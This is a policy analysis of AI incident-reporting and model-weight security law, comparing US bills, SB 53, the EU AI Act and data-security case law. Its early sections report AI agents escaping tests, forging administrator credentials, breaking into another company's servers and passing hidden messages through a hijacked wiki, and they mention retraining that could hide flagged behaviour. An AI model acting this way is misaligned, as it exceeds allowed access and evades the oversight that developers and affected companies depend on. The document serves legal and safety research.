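A lab's most capable model is often unreleased, and its staff may use it for months. The law firm O'Melveny explains that SB 53 requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risk from internal use and report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to Goodwin (2025), another law firm, an incident report must also disclose whether the incident was associated with internal use.

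The FRONTIER Act copies both requirements and adds that a very large developer's outside assessor must also examine internal use. But it omits one item that California requires safety frameworks to cover, the risk that a model used internally will circumvent oversight. Under the July text, a framework must explain how the developer decides whether to use a model internally, but not how it would contain the model afterwards. Congress could add California's wording in one line.

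"Internal use" may also be too narrow. A developer could argue that a model still in training is not yet in use, and OpenAI's agents first got around their restrictions during training. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk avoids this gap by covering "development, storage, use, or deployment".

### The July incident under four definitions

SB 53 was in force in July 2026. The FRONTIER Act, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the AI Kill Switch Act are only bills, so their application to the incident is hypothetical. For all four, we assume that both OpenAI models were large enough to be covered and that no agent copied any weights, as OpenAI's account suggests.

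Under SB 53, the incident was not a reportable loss of control, because there were no reported injuries. Whether the deception clause applies is less clear. Agents forged administrator credentials for one of OpenAI's servers, which plausibly counts as a deceptive technique against the developer's controls. The exemption for tests probably doesn't apply, since OpenAI designed its tests to elicit attacks on assigned software, not to elicit deception of OpenAI itself. But the company could argue that agents looking for test answers did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. Its own description of the incident as a "warning shot" would weaken that argument.

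The FRONTIER Act has the same deception clause, and its loss-of-control clause would probably cover the incident as well. A court would likely conclude that an escape from a test counts, because the drafters exempted some tests from the deception clause but none from the loss-of-control clause. On that reading, OpenAI might have owed a report weeks before the break-in, because one of its teams saw agents reach the internet without permission in late May. But if "loss of control" applies only when the developer cannot stop the model, OpenAI would have had nothing to report under that clause.

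The AI Incident Reporting Act addresses the incident most clearly. The bill lists getting around safeguards and gaining unauthorised access to systems, and the agents did both. A developer can claim the exemption for tests only if an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour was its sole cause, the model was not in production, and the behaviour did not indicate how the model would act in deployment. OpenAI could not meet the first condition because similar behaviour had appeared in training. The incident would therefore have been reportable if the Commerce Department had already designated the models as covered.

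The AI Kill Switch Act probably excludes the incident its sponsors cited, because it exempts tests. Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) points out that the draft is dated 13 July, before either company had disclosed anything, so the sponsors did not write it with this incident in mind.

The exemption for red-teaming may not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. But the bill also exempts "other structured testing", which it does not define. The activity in May and June is harder to exclude because it took place during training rather than testing. Even then, it is doubtful that the bill covers a model that OpenAI never offered to anyone. It would more easily cover GPT-5.6 Sol, and also other models if "a covered technology of such covered entity" includes everything a qualifying company has built.

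The bill directs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" but not "covered incident". The agency could therefore extend the bill to unreleased models, but Congress itself would have to fix the exemption for testing. The law firm Buchanan nonetheless describes the bill as letting the agency decide which companies, models and incidents are covered.

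### The EU's market test

In the EU, the first question is whether the AI Act covers the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains that the duties in Article 55 begin once a provider places a model on the market. Huxiu notes that the act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The research model behind most of the July activity was never on the market.

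Hardwareluxx, citing Euronews, reports that experts therefore think the act does not apply to such incidents. A Commission official disagreed, saying the act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement is one basis for applying the act to this incident, but the next escape may involve only an unreleased model.

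The official's reading is sensible as policy but hard to support from the text. It would also start the developer's duties only when the model escapes, which is too late to require safe containment. The market test made more sense when the main danger was a faulty product in customers' hands. Now a lab can have fewer duties for a dangerous model if it doesn't release it. The EU could correct this by applying the security and incident duties from the start of training for any developer that already has a covered model on the market.

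Article 55 requires providers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the act is not entirely clear about what qualifies as serious. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages. They had written about 18,000 posts in two months before outside researchers found them. OpenAI filed a report with the Commission, although nobody had shown any measurable harm. The Next Web observes that misbehaviour without a concrete consequence has no obvious reporting deadline in the EU.

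### Routine test results and late thresholds

Developers test models by trying to make them misbehave, so a law that counts every attempt as an incident could require many reports about ordinary research. Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three break-ins by agents at other organisations, Hardwareluxx reports. Suppose agents had also tried something forbidden, without success, in 1% of those runs. A law that counted attempts would have required more than 1,400 reports, and officials would have had trouble finding the three serious cases among them.

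If a legal duty begins when a developer notices bad behaviour in a model, the developer has a reason to monitor less closely. The developer might also retrain the model until the monitors stop flagging it, which could remove the behaviour or merely hide it.

This objection applies most strongly to the AI Incident Reporting Act. The bill exempts evasion and deception that occur during tests, but it does not extend that exemption to dangerous capabilities, which are a separate category. A model that did very well on a hacking benchmark could therefore trigger a report without leaving the test environment. The bill does direct the Commerce Department to minimise undue burdens, and it restricts the use of reports against the developers that file them.

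Supporters of broad definitions reply that a law that applies only after serious harm can't prevent that harm. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argues in the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* that leaders need to learn of risks before incidents become bigger threats. In SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Nothing in OpenAI's account of the July incident suggests losses on that scale, but the incident showed that agents could break into another company without anyone directing them to, and that their developer could take nine days to notice.

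High thresholds also limit the government's power to intervene. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model in an emergency only if the catastrophic risk was "present or impending". The AI Kill Switch Act would allow an order only after a covered incident had occurred. Some covered incidents require no harm, but other unintended conduct counts only if it kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage.

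The reply is somewhat unfair, because "catastrophic risk" covers the risk of a disaster and so can apply before anyone is hurt. But the developer has to judge whether a small failure points to a much larger danger, and a developer in a hurry to release its model has a reason to decide that it doesn't.

The AI Incident Reporting Act offers a partial compromise by covering near misses. A developer would have to report an incident that was reasonably likely to happen, would have posed a serious risk, and failed to happen only through luck or someone else's action. This excludes cases where the developer's safeguards worked, and therefore many routine test results. The rule would be hard to apply, though, because a developer would have to prove what would have happened otherwise.

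A simpler rule would depend on whether the model crossed a boundary. Before each training run or test, the developer would write down which computers, accounts and files the model may affect. The developer would have to report any action that affected anything else, even if it happened in a test or caused no harm, and would include failed attempts in a periodic summary. To stop developers from drawing the boundary too widely, the law could treat other people's systems as outside it unless their owners had agreed.

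Under this rule, OpenAI would have had to report the unauthorised internet access it saw in late May. The rule would also cover the German wiki and Anthropic's three cases. A definition based on evasion could miss Anthropic's cases, because those tests already had an internet connection and the models had no barrier to get around.

### Requiring containment

A duty to report incidents helps regulators and other developers learn from them, but it doesn't require the developer to prevent the next one. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's original sponsors, called in August 2026 for it to include language on containment. The SAFE AI Act would instead discourage unintended actions by making developers liable for them.

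The AI Kill Switch Act is the only one of these American texts that would require a specific technical defence. A covered company would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. When setting the exact rules, officials would have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model or disabling one capability, and the risk of a shutdown disrupting critical infrastructure. These provisions are useful because a hospital or power company may depend on the model that the government wants to switch off.

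A means of shutdown would not have prevented the July break-in. The agents were running on OpenAI's computers while they acted on Hugging Face's, so OpenAI could have halted them at any time, but it didn't know it needed to. A containment duty would therefore have to include monitoring that can detect an escape quickly, as well as limits on what agents can reach. OpenAI's response includes more isolated test environments, less internet access, tighter control over model weights and much more monitoring of agents' reasoning. Congress could require such safeguards from the first day of training.

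Limiting access to the weights deserves priority, because a shutdown switch works only on computers that the developer controls. If a model copied its weights to an outside server, the copy would keep running even if the developer turned off every machine it owned.

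## How the law states the level of security required

A legislature that wants AI labs to limit access to model weights could cap the number of people who may read them. It could describe an attacker that the lab must keep out and leave the method to the lab. It could also ask for "reasonable" limits, or penalise the lab for departing from a plan that the lab wrote itself. The table gives an invented clause for each approach.

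| Form of duty | Sample clause | What an inspector would check |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | No more than 50 people may have permission to read model weights, and each must log in with a hardware security key. | The list of permissions and the keys |
| Outcome-based | The developer must be able to prevent ten professionals with $1 million from copying its model weights. | Whether the defences would stop such an attack |
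| Risk-informed | The developer must meet SL3, or SL4 if its model could help a novice make a biological weapon. | What the model can do, then the defences |
| Hybrid | The developer must encrypt stored weights and show that its defences as a whole meet SL3. | The encryption, then the defences |
| Reasonable care | The developer must take reasonable measures to prevent unauthorised copying of its model weights. | What a careful developer would have done |
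| Own plan | The developer must publish a plan for securing its model weights and follow it. | Whether the developer followed its plan |

### RAND's comparison of older regimes

Most of these forms have a long history in other industries. Mitch and colleagues compared the security rules for chemical plants, the power grid, nuclear reactors, classified information, defence contractors' data, government cloud services, health records and payment cards. These are eight regimes, although the researchers count seven and omit the cloud programme from one table. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, mainly about which defences labs find hardest and how the government could help. Few interviewees worked at an AI lab at the time, and some federal officials were reluctant to take part during the change of administration in early 2025.

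The researchers found no single best way to state the required level of security. Precise rules are easier to understand and enforce. Flexible standards suit industries whose firms differ and allow for new defences, but they require more expertise from both firms and regulators. There is little public data on how secure the regulated firms are, so these trade-offs are informed judgements, and the researchers could not tell which approach produces the best security. Even good data on breaches would be hard to compare across industries, since a hospital and a reactor face different attackers.

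### Naming the measure or the result

A prescriptive standard covers only what its drafters thought of. The sample clause above caps the number of people who can read the weights. A lab could comply and still give read access to thousands of AI agents, which few drafters would have thought to count in 2024.

Prescriptive rules work best where firms are alike. The payment-card standard can specify network controls and tests in detail because shops and banks handle the same kind of data. One security manager told Mitch and colleagues that the rules on classified information were easier to follow because they were unambiguous. Other interviewees found such rules too rigid, and a cybersecurity expert warned that firms may complete the checklist and assume they are secure. The payment-card standard reduces this rigidity by letting a business substitute another measure if it can show that the substitute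 achieves the same objective.

There are few frontier labs, and they store the same kind of asset on similar hardware. This favours prescriptive rules for basic measures such as encryption and multifactor authentication, which no serious lab should need the freedom to skip.

An outcome-based standard allows for differences between sites. Mitch and colleagues give the example of a university that keeps dangerous chemicals in one building. A rule requiring a fence would make the university enclose much of an open campus, whereas a duty to control access would let it put locks and guards on the building.

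Security outcomes are hard to observe. An inspector can measure a factory's emissions, but a lab may go years without a theft despite poor security, or suffer one despite good security. In practice the inspector has to judge the lab's defences, which again requires deciding which measures are good enough.

Testers can answer part of that question by trying to break in. A realistic test of whether a lab meets the sample clause would cost up to $1 million, which a regulator could afford for a handful of labs. The same kind of test at SL5 would cost up to $1 billion and take years, so a regulator would have to rely on experts' opinions instead.

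### The chemical-plant rules

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards show how an outcome-based regime works over time. The US government worried that terrorists might sabotage a chemical plant or steal from one, and more than 89 million people live or work within two miles of the sites. The rules applied only to plants that held certain quantities of dangerous chemicals and that officials had designated high-risk.

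Each of these plants had to meet 18 standards, which covered objectives such as deterring theft, controlling access and securing computer systems. The plant assessed its own vulnerabilities, then wrote a site security plan explaining how it would meet the standards. Officials reviewed the plan and often helped to improve it. Congress had barred them from rejecting a plan merely because it lacked a particular measure, so an official who thought a plant needed a fence had to show that without one the plan would not meet a standard.

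The duty to secure computer systems aged well, as outcome standards are supposed to, but the guidance on how to meet it did not. Mitch and colleagues cite a 2020 Government Accountability Office review, which found that the Department of Homeland Security had not reviewed or updated its cybersecurity guidance for the plants in more than a decade. Some plants no longer considered it relevant. The department had issued the guidance in 2009, a year before researchers discovered Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges by tampering with their industrial controls.

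A firm under an outcome standard still needs to know what officials will accept, so guidance has to supply the detail that the drafters left out of the law. Guidance is easier to amend than a statute, but it goes out of date if nobody amends it. This would be a worse problem for AI, where guidance from ten years ago would be older than the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's leading language models. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to review the minimum requirements for frameworks at least once a year. That is a useful safeguard, although the Under Secretary could decide each year that no update was necessary.

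In 2023 Congress let the legal authority for the chemical rules expire, so the responsible agency can no longer enforce them. The plants still have the chemicals, but following their security plans is now voluntary. An AI security law with an expiry date would carry the same risk.

### Tiers of risk

The chemical rules were also partly risk-informed, since they exempted plants with few dangerous chemicals. The SAFE-AI plan from Mitch and colleagues combines all three approaches. Every covered lab would take a baseline set of prescribed measures. Developers in the highest tier, for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, would also have to meet outcome standards for resisting attacks by states. A middle tier would start at 10^23 operations, and developers below that would register their models and certify their own compliance.

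Even the lowest tier would have to take the baseline measures, which the researchers suggest could match SL3. Training a model with 10^22 operations would take about 7,000 hours on one H100 chip running at 40% of its top speed, which costs about $21,000 at $3 an hour. At SL3, its developer would have to protect it against ten professionals with $1 million, enough to train 40 such models. An SL1 or SL2 baseline would make more sense for that tier.

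The researchers aim for SL3 and SL4 in the outcome standards, although their goal of stopping sophisticated states is closer to SL5. A statute should state the intended level in the clause itself, because a court will apply the clause's wording and may never look at the drafters' notes.

Risk-informed rules often also require a firm to assess its own risks. Small health-care providers have struggled to do this under HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, because they lack in-house expertise. Large AI labs have the expertise, but they have an incentive to rate their risks as low. A regulator should therefore assign the tier, as the SAFE-AI plan proposes, and leave the lab to find the weaknesses in its own network.

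### Plans that developers write for themselves

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both require a large developer to follow its own written safety framework. Chemical plants wrote their own plans too, but officials approved each plan against the 18 standards. Under SB 53, no official has to approve a developer's framework or measure it against a required level of security.

Suppose one lab's plan promises "appropriate access controls, which we review regularly", and a second lab's plan promises to cancel a departing employee's access within 24 hours. If the second lab takes 30 hours, it has broken its plan, and in California it could face a penalty of up to $1 million. The first lab could take three weeks and still plausibly argue that it complied. The second lab handled the departure far more safely, but its lawyers would now advise it to copy the first lab's wording.

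Publication discourages vague plans to some extent, because customers, journalists and the lab's own staff can compare them, and a lab may not want to have the vaguest one. A developer can answer that a detailed public plan would help attackers. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives would largely remove that excuse, because a developer could leave cybersecurity details out of the public version but would have to send the Under Secretary the full text. A lab could therefore state exact numbers confidentially, but outsiders couldn't see the most important promises or press the lab to improve them.

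A large developer could also withdraw an inconvenient commitment from its framework. It would have to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change, but the bill doesn't require anyone to approve the justification. The yearly auditor would then compare the developer's conduct with the weaker framework.

Self-written plans have advantages, because a lab knows its own systems better than any official does and can adopt a new defence without waiting for a regulator. The chemical regime kept those advantages and still had an outside standard for judging the plan.

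### How far federal minimums would help

The FRONTIER Act would add an outside standard, the Under Secretary's minimum requirements, due about six months before the first frameworks. If those requirements made every large developer meet SL3 and state how quickly it cancels access, the first lab's vague sentence would no longer be enough. SB 53 gives no official the power to set such requirements.

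A developer could challenge such requirements in court. The bill requires a framework to include "information relating to how" the developer secures its weights, and the developer could argue that this lets the Under Secretary decide what the framework discusses but not how strong the security must be. The government would have a good reply, because the bill defines a framework as a set of protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, and minimum requirements for mitigation would naturally cover how strong it must be. But since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), federal courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. Congress could avoid the dispute by expressly authorising "minimum levels of security for model weights".

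Minimums would also leave developers with a reason to be vague about any security they provide above the minimum. A developer that could reach SL4 would gain nothing legally by promising it. Congress could reduce this problem by giving developers time to correct breaches of promises that exceed the minimum, while keeping full penalties for falling below it.

It is unclear whether Trahan's revised bill, which according to Hashim and colleagues sets no binding safety standards, keeps the minimum requirements. She may have dropped them or kept them as rules about what a document must contain. The SAFE AI Act would instead require models to meet safety standards that the government sets. Those standards would need to cover the developer's security as well as the model's behaviour, because a model can pass every safety test and still be stored on a poorly secured server.

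### Reasonable care and the Hand formula

A duty of "reasonable" care, like the one in SB 1047, doesn't need officials to update it, but firms may not know in advance what it requires. Comparing a lab with its peers is a weak guide to what is reasonable when it has few peers and all of them may be careless.

American negligence law has a well-known way to make the word more precise. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a federal appeals court considered a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that whether the owner should have kept an attendant aboard depended on three things: the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of an accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). The owner is negligent if it omits a precaution when:

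B < P × L

Few precautions eliminate a risk, so for a security measure P should be the amount by which the measure reduces the probability. Suppose a lab's model has expected benefits of $10 billion a year. There is a 1% chance each year that thieves steal it and cause a disaster costing $50 billion, so the expected loss is $500 million a year. Better access controls would cost $20 million a year and cut the chance to 0.4%. The expected loss they avoid is:

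(0.01 − 0.004) × $50 billion = $300 million

The controls cost $20 million and avoid $300 million in expected losses, so a lab that omits them is negligent under the Hand formula. If moving the weights to an isolated data centre would cost another $1 billion a year and reduce the chance from 0.4% to 0.1%, it would avoid only $150 million in expected losses, and the lab could reasonably decline under the same formula.

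### The FRONTIER Act's balancing test

Under the FRONTIER Act's definition of "acceptable" mitigation, a model's total anticipated benefits must instead outweigh its total catastrophic risk. In the same example, benefits of $10 billion outweigh an expected loss of $500 million, so the lab passes without the $20 million controls.

The lab would keep passing until the yearly chance of disaster exceeded 20%, because 20% of $50 billion is $10 billion. It could dismiss most of its security staff and still meet the definition. The test is also weakest for the labs with the most useful models. If the expected benefits doubled to $20 billion, the tolerable chance of disaster would double to 40%, even though a more useful model is probably more attractive to thieves.

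The FRONTIER Act's test is in effect the Hand formula applied only to the precaution of withholding the model, with every cheaper precaution left out. The cost of withholding is the benefit that the public and the developer forgo. The test can therefore identify a model that is too dangerous to release at all. For example, a model with benefits of $100 million and a remaining expected loss of $200 million would fail, however carefully its developer had chosen its defences.

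Both tests depend on probabilities that nobody knows well. Rough estimates are less of a problem for the Hand formula when a precaution is cheap. If the true chance of disaster were 0.1% instead of 1%, and the controls still removed 60% of it, they would avoid $30 million in expected losses and remain worth buying. The FRONTIER Act's test also needs an estimate of everything good the model will do, such as drugs it may help discover, and the developer has a strong incentive to make that estimate high. The Hand formula requires somebody to put a price on deaths, and the bill's test has a similar weakness because it weighs deaths against benefits.

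Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the bill's model of independent verification, praises the bill for setting one public standard without fixing a testing method in the statute, so that competing verifiers could improve their methods as the science advances. That is a good reason to leave the methods open, but better methods would only measure more accurately whether total benefits exceed total risk.

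The bill also sets no specific penalty for falling short of acceptable mitigation, though it would penalise a very large developer for not hiring a verifier or not responding to its report. The developer must describe what it has done or intends to do about the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier gives an opinion on whether that is adequate. The Under Secretary might require corrective action by regulation. Otherwise, the main federal power to force a change is an emergency order, which requires an imminent catastrophic risk. Fathom itself wants the government to have more tools to make companies close gaps earlier.

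One added sentence could correct the test by counting mitigation as acceptable only if the developer had also taken every available precaution that costs less than the expected catastrophic loss it would prevent. The comparison of total benefits and risks could remain a separate condition for releasing a model.

### Borrowing outside standards

A law can also adopt a level of security that experts have defined elsewhere. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer's framework to explain how the developer incorporates "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches", but the bill doesn't name any. A developer could therefore choose an easy standard, or describe how it had considered a hard one without meeting it.

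Several published standards are relevant, but none fits the need exactly. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls for any organisation's computers. In 2024 it published SP 800-218A, guidance on developing generative AI securely, including how to protect model weights. In 2025 it began drafting sets of controls specifically for AI systems. That same year ETSI, a European standards body, published baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI.

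ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. A certificate shows that a company has a process for identifying and handling risks, but not that it could keep a criminal group from getting its model weights. None of these documents ranks protection by the strength of the attacker, as RAND's levels do. RAND, a research institute, proposed those levels without the formal process of comment and agreement behind a NIST or ISO standard.

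In 2025, Mitch and colleagues described AI security standards as underdeveloped and considered widely accepted standards essential for any future regime. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the June 2026 draft would have authorised $100 million a year for three years for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose tasks would have included developing voluntary standards for AI security.

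In the EU's more formal system, a company that follows a "harmonised standard", which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, is legally presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. But the standards that the Commission requested for the AI Act in 2023 concern high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, rather than general-purpose models. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk can rely on the Code of Practice until a harmonised standard is published. A developer that follows neither the code nor a standard must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying.

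Outside standards can be too lenient when the regulated industry writes them. A federal review found that the power grid's rules, drafted by an industry body, did not fully cover a leading set of cybersecurity practices. Frontier labs would have even more influence over an AI standard, because they employ many of the people who understand the subject. A regulator should therefore be free to add stricter requirements when it adopts a standard.

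A statute that names the 2026 edition of a standard will still require that edition in 2036, while one that requires "the latest edition" lets the private body that writes the standard change the law without a vote or a public hearing. The usual compromise is for an agency to adopt a specific edition by regulation and replace it with a newer one after public comment. The FRONTIER Act's yearly review would give the Under Secretary a regular occasion to do so.

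## What vague security standards do to courts, regulators and firms

If a law neither describes the security it requires nor adopts an outside standard, a judge may have to decide after a breach whether a firm's security was "reasonable" or "appropriate". American and European judges already do this in cases about stolen personal data. They have mostly accepted vague wording in the law itself, but the wording has caused more trouble when regulators tried to fine firms or order them to improve their security.

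### A general ban on unfair practices

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, polices data security largely through a 1938 ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", which doesn't mention computers. In 2008 and 2009 hackers broke into the systems of the hotel company Wyndham three times and obtained payment card details of more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. The FTC sued Wyndham in 2012, alleging that it let its hotels store card details in readable text and that at least one hotel used "micros" as both the user name and the password for a system made by Micros.

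Under the US Constitution, the government cannot punish anyone under a law that fails to give fair notice of what it prohibits. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), Wyndham argued that nobody had told it which security practices the law required. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this defence. Wyndham wanted "ascertainable certainty" about what the FTC required, a strict test that applies when a court defers to an agency's interpretation of a law. But the company had also insisted that the court owed the FTC no deference. The judges therefore interpreted the statute themselves and applied a test that is easier for the government to meet, under which a civil law regulating business fails only if it is so vague that it amounts to no standard at all.

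The court found that the ban on unfair practices gave Wyndham fair notice. Under a 1994 amendment, the FTC can call a practice unfair only if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that other benefits do not outweigh. The court read this as a cost-benefit test, much like the Hand formula, and held that a firm has fair notice if it can reasonably foresee that a court might find against it. The judges accepted that some cases would be borderline, but found that Wyndham's was not. According to the FTC, the company had no firewall at critical points in its network and did not watch for malware the hackers had used before. The FTC had also published a guide in 2007 that recommended firewalls and strong passwords, and had filed complaints against other companies over similar failings.

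The ruling came before any trial, and the court only assumed that Wyndham's security was unfair. Wyndham settled in December 2015, so no court decided whether it was.

A statutory duty to take "reasonable" care of model weights would probably survive the same challenge. But the court noted that harsher penalties can require clearer notice, and the FRONTIER Act's penalties reach $1 million a day. It also said that courts seem to expect more clarity from an agency's regulations than from a statute. A phrase that would survive in a statute might therefore be open to challenge if the Under Secretary of Commerce repeated it in a regulation without adding detail.

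### An order to be "reasonably" secure

LabMD was a small cancer-testing laboratory. In 2005 someone, probably the billing manager, installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on the billing manager's computer, against company policy. The program later exposed a 1,718-page file with the personal details of 9,300 people. A security company, Tiversa, downloaded the file in 2008 and tried to sell LabMD its services, falsely claiming that the file was spreading online. LabMD refused, and Tiversa arranged for the FTC to receive the file.

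In 2016 the FTC ruled that LabMD's security was unreasonable. Its order, which would last at least 20 years, required the company to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. The Eleventh Circuit's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018) set the order aside. The court assumed, without deciding, that careless data security can be an unfair practice. It objected to the order because LabMD could face a penalty of up to $41,484 a day for disobeying an instruction it had no sure way of understanding.

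The court imagined a hearing at which the FTC accuses LabMD of breaking the order by leaving out some measure, "x". The FTC's expert testifies that a reasonable programme must include x, and LabMD's equally qualified expert disagrees. The judge cannot tell from the order who is right, so the FTC cannot prove a violation by the "clear and convincing" evidence it needs. If the judge ordered LabMD to add x anyway, the FTC could return to ask for y and then z, and the judge would be managing the company's security.

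This is consistent with *Wyndham*, even though judges and juries in negligence cases often choose between experts. In those cases they decide whether someone broke a general legal duty, while the judge at the hearing in *LabMD* would decide whether the company had disobeyed a direct order. Courts demand more precision in an order because the penalty is for disobedience.

Lawyers disagreed about how much the decision mattered. *For LabMD, the Devil Is in the Not-So-Well Specified Details* (Manne, Hurwitz and Stout, 2018) reports that Berin Szóka saw it as a long-awaited rebuke to the FTC, while Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog called it "quite narrow". Boshell, in *The LabMD Case and the Evolving Concept of "Reasonable Security"*, thought it put the FTC's existing orders in doubt. Later events support the narrow reading. The FTC kept bringing data-security cases, and in January 2020 it announced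 that its new orders were more specific, requiring measures such as yearly staff training, access controls and encryption.

The court suggested that a narrow order to stop employees from installing unauthorised programs would have been enforceable. Similarly, a regulator enforcing a "reasonable security" law against an AI lab could order it to cancel departing employees' access within 24 hours, but could not just order it to secure its weights reasonably. The vague statute therefore only postpones writing precise requirements until a regulator acts against a particular firm.

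### A rule requiring "a mechanism"

The University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center lost patients' data three times. In 2012 a thief stole a laptop with data on 29,021 people, and a trainee lost a USB drive. A visiting researcher lost another drive in 2013. All three devices were unencrypted, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) fined the centre $4,348,000 under HIPAA, the health-privacy law.

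A HIPAA regulation requires an organisation to "implement a mechanism" to encrypt patients' data, unless it adopts a reasonable alternative. M.D. Anderson had a written encryption policy, gave its staff encryption devices and trained them to use the devices. In *University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center v. HHS* (2021), the Fifth Circuit held that this was a mechanism, even though three people had not used it. The regulation didn't specify how well a mechanism must work or how strictly an organisation must enforce it. The judges reasoned that, on HHS's reading, a hospital that protected a million drives with military-grade encryption but missed three would also have broken the rule.

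The court had three other grounds for cancelling the fine:

- HHS had not shown that anyone outside the centre received the data, which the separate rule on disclosure required.
- It had imposed no penalty on another hospital, Cedars-Sinai, after a burglary involving an unencrypted laptop with data on more than 33,000 patients, and it did not explain the difference.
- It had exceeded the limits that Congress set on fines. During the appeal the government conceded that it could not defend more than $450,000.

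The court would therefore have overturned this fine even if the encryption rule had been better worded. But a rule that required encryption of "every portable device that holds patients' data" would have prevented the argument over what counts as a mechanism. Under SB 53, a lab that promised in its framework only to "maintain an encryption programme" could use M.D. Anderson's defence.

The comparison with Cedars-Sinai matters especially for vague standards. According to Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog, HHS must now consider the penalties it gave similar organisations. Comparing penalties is fairly easy when the organisations broke the same precise rule. But a regulator that fined one AI lab for "unreasonable" security and spared another would have to explain why their quite different defences deserved different treatment.

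### Who has to prove that security was adequate

In July 2019 hackers broke into the Bulgarian tax agency and published data on more than six million people. Several hundred of them sued. One woman asked for 1,000 leva, about €510, because she feared criminals might use her data to blackmail or kidnap her. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires security that is "appropriate" given the risk, the state of the art and the cost. A Bulgarian court dismissed her claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency's security was inadequate.

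In *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a breach alone does not prove that security was inappropriate, because the GDPR requires organisations to manage risk, not to eliminate it. But the defendant agency had to prove that its measures were appropriate, because the court reasoned that people could otherwise rarely use their right to compensation. The ruling gives organisations a reason to prepare their evidence before a breach.

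National courts must identify the risks and then check whether the measures fit them, including how the organisation applied the measures and what effect they had in practice. M.D. Anderson's written policy would not have been enough under this test. A judge may use an expert's report but need not always order one, and may not simply adopt its conclusion. The court's press release, *Cybercrime* (2023), adds that an attack by outsiders does not excuse an organisation unless the organisation proves that it was in no way responsible for the damage.

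The EU AI Act is a separate law, but its requirement of "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable models is similarly open-ended, and judges may well apply the same reasoning to it. Putting the burden of proof on the developer suits AI security because an outsider can't see a lab's access logs or network design, but it doesn't define "adequate" for the lab in advance.

### How uncertainty changes what firms spend

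A firm that doesn't know what a court will require might spend too much on security to be safe, or too little in the hope of escaping liability. Calfee and Craswell showed that either can happen even if the firm cares only about its average profit, in an FTC working paper titled *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985). They also published a related article, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986).

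Suppose a lab can spend $10 million, $20 million, $30 million or $40 million a year on security, and a breach would cost other people $300 million.

| Security spending | Chance of a breach | Expected loss | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | 20% | $60m | $70m |
| $20m | 10% | $30m | $50m |
| $30m | 6% | $18m | $48m |
| $40m | 5% | $15m | $55m |

The best choice for society is $30 million. Spending another $10 million would avoid only $3 million in expected losses.

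Under a clear rule, a court would hold the lab liable for a breach only if it had spent less than $30 million. Under a vague standard, the lab can only guess. Suppose the chance that a court finds it at fault after a breach is 98% if it spent $10 million, 90% at $20 million, 70% at $30 million and 10% at $40 million. The lab's own expected cost is:

spending + (chance of a breach × chance that someone pursues it × chance that a court finds fault × $300m)

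| Security spending | Vague standard, every breach pursued | Vague standard, one in five pursued | Clear rule, every breach pursued | Clear rule, one in five pursued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | $68.8m | $21.8m | $70m | $22m |
| $20m | $47.0m | $25.4m | $50m | $26m |
| $30m | $42.6m | $32.5m | $30m | $30m |
| $40m | $41.5m | $40.3m | $40m | $40m |

If regulators or victims pursue every breach, the lab's cheapest option under the vague standard is to spend $40 million. The last $10 million does little for security, but it cuts the chance of losing in court from 70% to 10%. If regulators or victims pursue only one breach in five, the lab spends $10 million.

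If only one breach in five leads to a case, the lab also spends just $10 million under the clear rule, so clearer wording would help only if enforcement were stronger. With these numbers, the clear rule produces the right spending once regulators or victims pursue more than a third of breaches. The vague standard does so only once they pursue about 70%, and above 90% it makes the lab overspend.

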